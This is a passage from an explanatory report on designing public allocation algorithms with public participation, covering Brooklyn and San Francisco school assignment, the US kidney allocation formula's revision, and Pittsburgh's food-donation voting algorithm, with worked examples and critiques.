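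The evidence on achievement is weaker. WXY matched the district's pupils with similar ones elsewhere in the city. In 2018–19 priority pupils scored 4 per cent higher than their matches in both maths and English. By 2022–23 they were 7 per cent ahead in maths and 5 per cent ahead in English. Over the same period, the lead for all the district's pupils fell from 8 to 7 per cent in maths and from 7 to 5 per cent in English. Priority pupils may therefore have gained, and there is no sign of serious harm. But WXY did not match pupils on their earlier test scores, so the changes may partly reflect which pupils joined or left the district's schools.

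The plan also had a side effect on school funding. Schools can receive federal money under the Title I programme if at least 60 per cent of their pupils come from low-income families. The district's average is slightly below that, so if every school matched it exactly, none would qualify. One school has lost the money since the plan began, and two more are close to the cut-off. The working group had foreseen this and asked the city to protect the schools' funding.

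The lottery was still in use when WXY reported in 2024, and the city does not appear to have repealed it since. The district lowered the top of its target range from 75 to 70 per cent. It also opened a middle school in Red Hook in 2022 and planned another in Sunset Park for 2024, after research led by local parents found that families wanted good schools close to home. Some other parts of Brooklyn have not followed; Cohen cites a surge in selective programmes in another district in 2023.

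### Why San Francisco gave up its algorithm

By 2022–23, 83 per cent of District 15's priority pupils were getting their first choice, up from 52 per cent before the plan. The figure for other pupils stayed about the same, at 46 per cent. San Francisco decided to abandon its algorithm even though its success rate for disadvantaged pupils was even higher at the time.

The city had introduced the algorithm in 2011, mainly to reduce racial isolation. Families could rank any school. If a school had too few places, siblings of current pupils came first, followed by children from areas with the lowest test scores. In December 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased since 2011 and voted to design a new system.

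San Francisco used a variant of top trading cycles. Each pupil points to their favourite school, and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. Wherever the arrows form a loop, every pupil in it gets the school they are pointing to, and the process repeats with those who remain. Like deferred acceptance, it in theory gives families no reason to misstate their preferences.

Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, investigated why it had failed. They interviewed 13 parents, read 12 online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. They then compared the designers' assumptions about families with what families did.

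The designers had assumed that families would know which schools they wanted and rank them honestly. San Francisco had 72 elementary programmes, and one parent compared touring them to a full-time job. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," said one. Strategic ranking was not supposed to help, but parents exchanged contradictory tips, such as listing as many schools as possible or listing only two.

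The designers had also assumed that the right to apply anywhere would give everyone the same opportunities. A parent without a car told the researchers about a school three blocks uphill that her child, who had special needs, could not have reached on a bad day. In 2017, 96 per cent of children with priority for disadvantaged areas got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children. Yet at the schools where the priority children enrolled, an average of 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, against 57 per cent at the other children's schools. The algorithm gave most of these families their first choice, but distance, limited information and worries about racism may all have affected which schools they chose.

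A third assumption was that competition would improve the schools. In practice, parents relied heavily on reputation and test scores to choose schools, and popular schools filled up while others struggled to attract pupils.

It is harder to say how much of the segregation the algorithm caused, because the study has no comparison group like the one in Brooklyn and segregation might have risen under another system too. The priority did help some children, in whose neighbourhood schools an average of only 32 per cent of third-graders met the standard. San Francisco's difficulties don't show that Brooklyn's method would fail there or anywhere else. District 15 had only 11 middle schools when its plan began, its pupils were older, and they lived on average less than half a mile from school. It also had screens to remove, and removing them changed which schools families thought were worth applying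 to.

Families' preferences can also change in other ways. In *Overcoming Racial Gaps in School Preferences*, Idoux and Corradini (2024) found that attending a more diverse middle school in New York can narrow racial differences in later school choices. A matching algorithm does not account for this effect because it treats each family's list of choices as fixed. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses San Francisco to illustrate the wider problem of distributing public resources according to individual preferences.

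Robertson and colleagues think that talking to families early in the design could have exposed the false assumptions. Gosciak and colleagues make a similar case for public deliberation in general. The parent without a car could have explained her problem in a minute, but only if she had been at the meeting. Robertson and colleagues wanted to study unequal access to schools, but they recruited parents through email and Facebook groups, and every household that gave its details included someone with a university degree.

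## The United States kidney allocation formula

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. When one becomes available from a deceased donor, a national computer program ranks the patients who could receive it. Rewriting the allocation rule took eleven years, from 2003 to 2014, compared with about a year for Brooklyn's working group to write its admission rule. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), the main history of the revision, David Robinson argues that patients, surgeons, officials and data scientists gradually built a formula that most of them could accept, and that designers of other public algorithms should learn from it.

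### Who sets the formula

In 1984 Congress ordered a national system to match organs with patients using computers and "established medical criteria." The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). A nonprofit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), runs the matching program.

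A specialist committee publishes a draft of each new rule, takes comments and sends a final version to OPTN's board for a vote. For larger changes, the committee also holds public hearings and forums. For one set of kidney changes described by OPTN (2019), the comment period lasted two months and the board's vote was scheduled two months later. Robinson explained in a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, that transplant patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the board's seats. They can therefore vote on rules as well as comment on them, but the other members can outvote them.

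A separate nonprofit, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), forecasts the effects of draft rules and reports on the effects of existing ones, so patients who want to argue about a draft don't need to hire their own statisticians.

Kidney medicine had involved laypeople long before this. In the early 1960s a Seattle doctor, Belding Scribner, found a way to keep people with kidney failure alive indefinitely on dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine. He had four machines and far more patients than they could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose among them. The public was appalled, partly because the committee seemed to prefer men with jobs and families. In OPTN's process, laypeople help shape a general rule, which is easier to defend and which they can debate in public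 without judging any particular patient.

### Ranking patients by years of life gained

By 2003 the formula depended mainly on how long people had been on the waiting list. An elderly patient might receive a young donor's kidney and die while it still worked, while a young patient might receive an older donor's kidney, outlive it and need another transplant. In 2004 the board asked for a study of a different goal, the extra life that each transplant would bring.

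The committee called its measure "life years from transplant", or LYFT. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) gives the definition, which in simplified form is

LYFT = expected years of life with the transplant − (0.8 × expected years on dialysis without it).

The formula counts each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, including any after a transplant fails, because patients report a lower quality of life on dialysis. Statisticians estimated the two lifespans from past patients' records, using facts such as age, diabetes and body mass index.

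Maya and Tom are two invented patients. Maya is 25 and can expect to live 25 more years with a transplant or 15 on dialysis. Tom is 60 and can expect to live 9 more years with a transplant or 5 without one.

Maya: 25 − (0.8 × 15) = 13

Tom: 9 − (0.8 × 5) = 5

A formula that used only LYFT would put Maya first, even though the transplant would lengthen Tom's remaining life by 80 per cent and hers by 67 per cent. Tom ranks lower because he has fewer years left to gain, and he would also rank below the next 25-year-old who joined the list.

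In February 2007, hundreds of people met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the idea. They included surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He told the meeting that ranking by life years could penalize him for looking after himself, because he would be older when he needed a transplant. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

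Robinson says that the attempt to rank patients purely by benefit ended after this meeting. OPTN's papers show a slower retreat. In 2008 the committee was still proposing to use LYFT, now combined with years on dialysis:

score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis

D runs from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst. The full formula also added up to four points for patients whose immune systems would reject many donors' kidneys. Suppose Maya has been on dialysis for one year and Tom for six. For a good kidney, with D at 0.2, Maya scores 8.7 and Tom 5.4. If their LYFT scores stayed the same, Tom would need over 14 years more dialysis than Maya to overtake her, but he can expect to live only five more years. For a poor kidney, with D at 0.9, Tom scores 5.9 and Maya 2.0. Older patients would still have received kidneys, but rarely the best ones.

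Many surgeons also had doubts. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues wrote that the American Society of Transplant Surgeons saw no clear agreement on using LYFT. After a second forum, in St Louis in January 2009, the committee turned to matching by age, which would have given patients within 15 years of the donor's age priority for most kidneys. In 2011 the committee heard that this might break the federal Age Discrimination Act, and it dropped the idea after taking legal advice.

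The two accounts differ on why LYFT failed. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that people at public meetings found it unfair, above all to older patients. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) gives a more practical reason. A patient's rank could have changed greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals would not have known whose medical tests to keep up to date. Both reasons may have mattered, so crediting the change in the formula to one patient's comments in Dallas would be too simple.

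### The compromise of 2014

The rule that took effect on 4 December 2014 uses expected survival only for the best 20 per cent of kidneys. When one of these becomes available, the 20 per cent of adults with the longest expected survival go ahead of most other adults, but behind children, previous living donors and people who are very hard to match. For most other kidneys, waiting time is again the main consideration for adults, who get one point for each year they wait. Maya would have priority over Tom for the best kidneys, but Tom would be ahead for the rest because he has six points and she has one.

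The committee also changed when a patient's waiting time starts. It used to start when a hospital put the patient on the list, which favoured people with good medical care. Under the new rule, a patient who joins the list late gets credit for all their earlier years on dialysis.

OPTN estimates survival from four facts: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. For people over 25 who are on dialysis and have neither diabetes nor a previous transplant, the calculation is

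score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a lower score means a longer expected life. Maya scores 0.22 and Tom 2.26, and age accounts for about four fifths of the difference. So the committee gave up matching by age but kept a calculation in which age is still very important. The formula also treats long dialysis in two opposite ways. It earns a patient waiting-time points, but it can push the same patient out of the group with first claim on the best kidneys.

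The score is a fairly weak predictor of survival. Given two patients, it correctly identifies the one who will live longer about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A model with every available factor reached only about 71 per cent. The committee thought the score was accurate enough to divide patients into two broad groups, which requires less precision than ranking them individually.

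### Testing drafts on a simulated waiting list

Participants could see the likely effects of a draft rule because SRTR had a program that simulated the whole system. The program applied the rule to a list of patients and a supply of kidneys, and counted who received a transplant. The committee reviewed more than 50 simulations between 2004 and 2012.

For the final proposal, SRTR first simulated the existing rule and checked that the results were close to what had happened in 2010. It then simulated three sets of changes, running each version ten times on a list of 122,669 patients. OPTN published charts of the results with the proposal, before the public commented and the board voted. The charts showed who would get the kidneys by age, ethnicity and blood type, next to each group's share of the waiting list.

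A webinar by UNOS (2012) compared five drafts from the whole debate:

| Draft rule | Life years gained | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching, with the best kidneys matched by expected survival | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Best kidneys matched by expected survival (the 2012 proposal) | 8,380 | 52% |

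Someone with no statistical training can see from this table what is lost when older patients get a fairer share. According to Robinson, SRTR's simulation of LYFT had shown that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple and the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. He thinks the committees rejected LYFT because they could see this effect so plainly.

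The simulations of the 2012 proposal also predicted higher transplant rates for Black and Hispanic patients. One change was meant to help people with blood type B, who typically waited longest, by letting some of them accept kidneys from certain donors with type A or AB. Nine local organisations had already tried this, and three had tried counting waiting time from the start of dialysis.

Such trials can reveal changes in behaviour that a simulation based on past records may miss. In 2005 OPTN gave children priority for kidneys from young deceased donors. Children then received fewer kidneys from living donors, perhaps because families felt less need to find a living donor. The committee had this in mind when it made time on dialysis at least 20 per cent of the 2008 score.

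The simulations were also slow. After the St Louis forum, the committee asked for simulations of six alternative systems, and SRTR's *Final Analyses for the OPTN Kidney Committee* (2010) is dated a year and a day after the forum. Drafts at a charrette are only days apart. The committee chose which drafts to simulate, so a patient with a different idea had to persuade its members first.

### After the change

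In the clearest reported result, Robinson found that the gap between racial groups in listed patients' monthly chance of receiving a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014. He credits the new way of counting waiting time, which gave a large boost to people who had joined the list late. This is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other changes that began on the same day.

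The estimated gain of 8,380 life years for each year of transplants is harder to check. The simulation predicted that half of the recipients would live more than 12.7 years, so half of the first year's patients should still be alive in 2027. OPTN had also hoped that hospitals would discard fewer kidneys. According to a February 2024 meeting summary (OPTN, 2024), the committee was still examining unused kidneys and trying to define which ones are "hard to place".

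The debate did little about geography. Kidneys went first to patients in the donor's local zone, and SRTR found that the zone affected a patient's chances more than any other factor that was supposed to be irrelevant. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone there who was less ill. Within days OPTN replaced the lung zones with circles around each donor's hospital, and it later made a similar change for kidneys. Robinson found hardly any discussion of geography in thousands of pages of records on the kidney formula, and concludes that an algorithm directs people's attention to some moral questions and away from others. But the committee did know about the geographic problem, because in its 2008 paper it listed unequal access by region among the system's faults and said that the new approach would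 not solve it.

### Race in the calculations

Race had also affected the formula in a less obvious way, through tissue matching. Early versions favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Close matches are more common within a racial group, so the rule tended to send white donors' kidneys to white patients, although Black Americans have kidney failure at about three times the rate of white Americans. As better drugs made close matching less important, OPTN removed some of the points for it in 1995 and more in 2003.

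The 2014 rule introduced a quality score for kidneys that counted the donor's race. The score assigned a kidney from a Black donor about a 20 per cent higher risk of failure than an otherwise identical kidney. A donor's diabetes added only 14 per cent. The committee had kept patients' race out of LYFT because hospitals might not record it consistently, but it did not apply that reasoning to donors. By February 2024 it was discussing a proposal from OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee to recalculate the score without race.

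A third calculation, the estimate of kidney function, affected when patients could begin to collect waiting time. Patients not yet on dialysis can begin once their estimate falls to 20 or below. A common equation gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. If it added 16 per cent, for example, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and could not begin to collect waiting time until the disease got worse.

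OPTN barred hospitals from using the race-based equation, and in 2023 it required them to apply to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of it. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports on a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, which found that transplant rates among Black patients rose after the 2023 policy. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, a specialist said that the increase did not reduce transplants for other groups and that getting onto the list is still the main difficulty.

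### Comparing aims two at a time

OPTN's next project, "continuous distribution", would replace the fixed categories with a single score. The 2014 rule gives patients in the top 20 per cent for expected survival priority for the best kidneys, even over patients just below the cutoff. A points system could give patients on either side of the cutoff nearly equal scores.

Someone has to decide how many points each aim is worth. Around 2022 OPTN asked patients, professionals and the public to compare the aims in pairs, saying which mattered more and by how much. Suppose a participant thinks long survival is twice as important as waiting time, and waiting time three times as important as being close to the donor. The ratio is 6 to 3 to 1, so the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the same person also says that survival is only four times as important as distance, the answers conflict and the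 method has to find the weights that fit them best. (A food charity in Pittsburgh used comparisons between possible recipients to model each participant's preferences.)

These weights are hard to interpret, because an aim with 30 per cent of the points may have much more or less than 30 per cent of the influence. For example, if everyone near the top of the list has waited about equally long, points for waiting will hardly change the order. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes the public's input and the first request for simulations. According to a progress report from OPTN (2024), the committee later worked with researchers at MIT, whose analysis showed members how changing an aim's priority would alter the results. Members set goals for the results and chose several optimised sets of weights for SRTR to simulate.

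One of the researchers was Dimitris Bertsimas, who had also worked on Boston's school timetable. He co-wrote *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025), which says that the tools for designing allocation rules had advanced little since simulation was introduced in 1995. The new tools are a clear improvement for the committee, but the public had to weigh the aims before it could see the effects of the weights. Boston had likewise asked parents about start times before they could see the effects of their answers.

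Temple (2025) published the committee's draft weights in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*. Commenters in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) called the approach promising and more equitable, but one person at a meeting said it closely resembled LYFT, which the transplant community had already rejected.

Later in 2025 HRSA ordered OPTN to pause work on the kidney points system. A review of cases where organisations offered organs out of the program's order had found a need for more consistency and better safeguards. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that officials and the board were considering three draft remedies in January 2026, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys. The remedies were then due to go out for public comment. Lungs already have a points system, and HRSA (2026) describes emergency changes to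 it. Work on the kidney version was still paused in January 2026, so patients remained under the 2014 categories with the newer geographic boundaries.

The pause was reasonable, because years of public debate over the order of the list make little difference if the people placing the organs don't follow it.

### Did slow deliberation produce a better formula?

The debate made the formula worse on the measure that the board first asked about. LYFT would have gained three times as many life years as the rule that replaced it. Robinson's argument therefore depends on valuing a fairer share for older patients and a rule that people accept, which are good reasons but not technical findings.

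Adopting the same rule five years earlier would have gained about 42,000 more life years, if the forecast of 8,380 a year was right. Some of the delay was useful, since the local trials and simulations produced evidence that a week-long meeting could not have. The year's wait for each new set of drafts is harder to justify.

Robinson thinks the length of the process helped people change their minds. Participants met in person over many years, and some activists were patients of the doctors who were making the policy. In his account they were "sort of worn down" until they would accept an imperfect compromise they had helped to make, though he doesn't claim they reached a consensus. This is hard to distinguish from exhaustion, which is also a risk at a charrette. His evidence may lean towards the participants' own view of their work. When he described the research in Stanford HAI's *Evolution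 of an Algorithm* (2020), it rested on documents and interviews with ten experts, including the surgeon who had led the committee.

Experts certainly had more influence than patients. Grawe, who spoke after lunch in Dallas, was the first speaker of the day without a medical degree or a doctorate. Hospitals' practical objections helped defeat LYFT, and lawyers' advice ended age matching. Robinson accepts that whoever translates a formula into plain language gains power over the debate, but he sees no way to include laypeople without translators. The experts also did not all want the same things. Many of the doctors and nurses who pushed to reduce tissue matching were Black and knew it was harming their patients.

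The process did least for people who never reached the waiting list. OPTN's 2008 paper reported that 341,000 Americans had kidney failure in 2005 and that fewer than 79,000 people were waiting for a kidney in 2008. Many of the others were too ill for surgery or would not have wanted it. But regulators judge hospitals partly by how well their transplant patients do, which gives hospitals a reason to turn away someone who has no car or nobody at home to help. At a meeting Robinson attended, one surgeon said, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". The credit for years on dialysis helps people who join the list late, but not those who never join. The committee wrote in 2008, correctly, that an allocation rule could do very little about poor access to care. But these patients also had little reason to attend a forum about the order of a list they were not on.

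## Pittsburgh: a food-donation algorithm built from participants' votes

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity, not a public agency, but its case is relevant to governments because researchers measured how an algorithm performed after participants designed it. The charity passes on food that shops and other businesses would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a nonprofit, such as a pantry or a shelter, to receive the food, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose a convenient recipient. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

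The charity wanted software to suggest recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but it tends to favour richer areas, where many donors are. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations worked on this balance for a year. Each participant built a separate model of their own judgement, and the models then voted on every donation, whereas Brooklyn's working group had written a single rule together. Two of the researchers had earlier co-written *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which proposes learning people's preferences to automate ethical decisions in general.

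### From single choices to a model

The researchers began with the factors that the models could use. They went back to earlier interviews about fair donation, and kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. The final list had eight:

- travel time from the donor
- the number of people the recipient serves
- the neighbourhood's median income
- its poverty rate
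- its access to fresh food
- the weeks since the recipient's last donation
- its donations over the past three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

They left out addresses and organisation types, which might have hinted at the race, sex or age of the people being fed and biased the answers.

Each participant then spent an hour looking at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and choosing one from each pair. One recipient might be ten minutes away in a fairly comfortable area, and the other thirty minutes away in a poor one. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. A recipient's score was the weighted sum of its factors, as in the simple model for housing inspections.

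People are not perfectly consistent, so the method assumes that each judgement includes some random error. In suitable units, the chance that someone picks recipient A over recipient B is

Φ(score of A − score of B),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A is ahead by one unit, it is 84 per cent. The software looks for the weights that make the participant's actual answers as likely as possible. The team also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted answers best and was the easiest to explain.

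In a second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, because their views had changed or they wanted a better model. In a third session, they looked at graphs of both models without knowing which was which, and went through the cases where the two gave different results. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written.

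Lee and colleagues tested the models of 14 participants on 50 new pairs each. On average, the learned models matched the person's choice 83 per cent of the time, and the written rules matched it 78 per cent of the time. The least accurate learned model was right 56 per cent of the time, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One employee found that the comparisons made her think about daily logistics, and her learned model favoured travel time, while the rule she wrote favoured income and poverty. She decided that the learned model was closer to what mattered in practice. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and his learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case reactions.

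### Letting the models vote

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count turns the rankings into points. If there are m recipients, a model gives m − k points to the one in position k, so the first gets m − 1 and the last gets none. The total for recipient x is

Borda score(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ × (m − kᵢ(x)),

where kᵢ(x) is the position of x in participant i's ranking and vᵢ is the number of votes that participant has.

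Suppose a shelter, a pantry and a youth club could all use a carload of food, and only nearness and need matter, each scored from 0 to 10. Three people have one vote each. Joan, who works for the charity, gives nearness 70 per cent of the weight. Vic, a volunteer, gives it 20 per cent, and Rosa, who runs a soup kitchen, gives it 50 per cent.

| Recipient | Nearness | Need | Joan's score | Vic's score | Rosa's score | Borda points |
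|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 9 | 1 | 6.6 (1st) | 2.6 (3rd) | 5.0 (3rd) | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Pantry | 6 | 6 | 6.0 (2nd) | 6.0 (2nd) | 6.0 (1st) | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Youth club | 3 | 8 | 4.5 (3rd) | 7.0 (1st) | 5.5 (2nd) | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

The pantry wins, although only Rosa put it first, because nobody put it last.

In the real project, all but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, put last or joint last the donors, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The researchers divided each group's share equally among its members, so the three employees had about 15 votes each and the eight people from recipient organisations had three each. The division of votes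 can matter as much as anyone's opinion about food. If Joan has five votes in the example and the others still have one each, the shelter wins with 10 points, ahead of the pantry with 8 and the club with 3.

The team chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates errors in the models' predictions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that it is likely to give the same result from people's predicted rankings as from their true ones. They also proved that a large family of rules based on majorities between pairs of options lacks this property. This is an advantage when models get about one choice in six wrong. However, an option can lose under the Borda count even if a majority of voters put it first, as Math in Society's *What's Wrong with Borda Count?* explains.

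The software showed the dispatcher the top 12 recipients for each donation and how each group had ranked them. The dispatcher still chose the recipient, and nearly all the participants were glad of that. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know which organisation loved peaches and baked pies with them.

### A replay of 1,760 donations

The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one. Lee and colleagues recruited everyone except the staff through an email to the charity's contacts and paid $10 an hour. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered questions about themselves had a university degree. Nobody took part as a client of the pantries and shelters. The charity had no contact details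 for clients, and the researchers thought that clients knew too little about how the food reached them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. (One of those organisations was an animal shelter.)

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018, with 380 possible recipients. They compared its first choices with the dispatchers' decisions.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
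|---|---|---|
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |

The Gini index measures inequality. Here it runs from 0, if every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, if one organisation gets them all. The typical drive was slightly shorter in the simulation, although the charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives.

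The more even distribution is weak evidence that participation mattered, because choosing recipients at random spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice left the poverty figures roughly the same as under the dispatchers. That shift must therefore come from the weights in the models, but it is fairly modest, at about three percentage points.

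The study did not compare the algorithm with one that the staff or the researchers had designed alone. The team had models of all three employees and could have replayed the same donations using only those models. Without that test, the results show that the algorithm did better than busy dispatchers, but not how much the other 20 participants contributed. The simulation checked whether recipients were open and took that type of food, but it could not test whether anyone would have answered the phone.

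In Indiana, experts designed a food-donation algorithm without a vote. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the platform they built, which sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks. Psomas had also worked on the Pittsburgh algorithm. The Indiana rule picks between the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, choosing whichever has received less food per person served. The team proved that no driver will have to travel more than three times the shortest route that passes a food bank. In simulations of Indiana, drivers went only 12 per cent further than that route on average, and the amounts of food per person became almost equal. The platform has been in use since April 2024. The design still required a decision about what fairness means, and the researchers chose equal food per person.

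### What participants said about it

Lee and colleagues report that every participant they asked considered the algorithm fairer, and trusted it and the charity more, because several groups had helped to build it. Eight became more sympathetic towards the charity, some after learning how hard the choices were.

These opinions are sincere, but they are weak evidence about the method. There was no comparison group, the people with the least time had already dropped out, and one donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A city that adopted the same software could not count on that trust. One volunteer trusted the charity less at the end because she had seen from the staff's models that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her.

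The models were useful to the staff regardless of whether people trusted them. Employees discovered that some of them had been favouring medium-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed a wide range of views. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," one employee said. The charity had been judging what its volunteers wanted by listening to the ones who complained.

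### Objections to collecting preferences

In each comparison, participants chose which of two organisations should get the food. They could not answer that the charity should buy a van, or that poor areas needed a grocery shop more than a carload of surplus bread. Robertson and Salehi make this objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, with San Francisco's schools as their example. A council of African American parents there wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which parents could not express by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi also doubt that people have fixed preferences, that preferences capture everything people value, and that adding them up shows what is best for the group.

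However, they say that the method can build trust where participants have roughly equal power and resources, and they cite the Pittsburgh project in support. They also like the idea of asking people about a system's settings as well as its results. This defence is stronger for the donors, volunteers and managers who took part than for the people who ate the food. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run participatory machine-learning projects. Many had trouble involving people who are affected by a system but don't use it directly, such as patients whose doctor uses a diagnostic tool.

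An interviewee who had worked on a different or unnamed resource-allocation system told Delgado and colleagues that people's priorities were often very different by the end of the process, and compared the work to "trying to hit a moving target".

Two studies have tried to measure the problem by asking people to choose between imaginary kidney patients. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked a small group the same questions ten times in two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people each complete three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order. People departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the case involved difficult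 trade-offs, which is where a charity or a hospital would most want guidance.

Models trained on each participant's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent. The least consistent participants' models also tended to get worse over time. Some participants used fewer factors in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

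The Borda count is a partial answer, because it can tolerate a good deal of random error. It doesn't help if many people change their minds in the same direction, for instance after a factory closes and a whole district becomes poorer. A better answer is to retrain the models, which takes each participant about an hour. Lee and colleagues planned a system that would let people update their models at any time, though someone would have to keep inviting them to do it.

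Combining many views can also override a minority's strong claim. In the example, Vic may believe that the youth club will close without this delivery, but his ballot gives the club only one point more than the pantry. With two recipients, a Borda count is a majority vote, so a group with 30 per cent of the votes that always disagrees with the rest will lose every time. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a milder version of the problem in a different method, which averages people's weights into one model. Even when everyone was honest, the minority won less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and its share shrank further as the groups' views moved apart. When people misreported their views to gain an advantage, the majority won every dispute in any stable outcome.

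Lee and colleagues think that such manipulation is unlikely in Pittsburgh, because nobody can foresee how their own model will affect thousands of future donations. That seems too confident, because the manager of a small pantry near several supermarkets can tell, without predicting individual donations, that a model favouring small, nearby recipients will help the pantry.

One possible technical answer to the minority problem is a voting rule that aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size over repeated decisions. A simple version would give extra votes to people who had lost recent rounds. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested several such rules on answers to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, using one model per country as the voters. An ordinary vote and a single model trained on everyone's answers made the same choice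 in 84 per cent of rounds, and the proportional rules matched those choices less often. According to the paper, the results don't justify using such models in practice. Balancing influence over many decisions would suit a charity with hundreds of donations a month better than a school district choosing one timetable.

Finally, a vote among models involves no discussion. In *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) argue that people need to hear one another's reasons on contentious questions, and suggest that participants write a policy proposal together instead of voting. The Pittsburgh participants did most of their work alone with a researcher. Only five attended the one group workshop, which lasted an hour and dealt with the voting method. Participants later saw each group's average model, and some tried to understand why others thought differently, but they had no chance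 to debate their differences.

Lee and colleagues accept that polarised groups might need a public forum as well, and suggest that people could use the models to start a conversation. This would fit a charrette quite well, because residents could build their models privately on the first day and spend the second discussing the cases where the models give different results. The organisers could also follow researchers in Montréal, who recorded the disagreement in residents' ratings of streets instead of averaging it out.

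### The tool the charity uses now

In 2016 the charity launched its own software platform, Food Rescue Hero, which similar organisations elsewhere also use. In July 2024 the platform's staff described a new feature, Suggested Nonprofits, and credited research with Min Kyung Lee, who had led the Pittsburgh study. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the software removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest. Recipients rank higher if they are near the donor or haven't had a recent donation, but a dispatcher still makes the decision.

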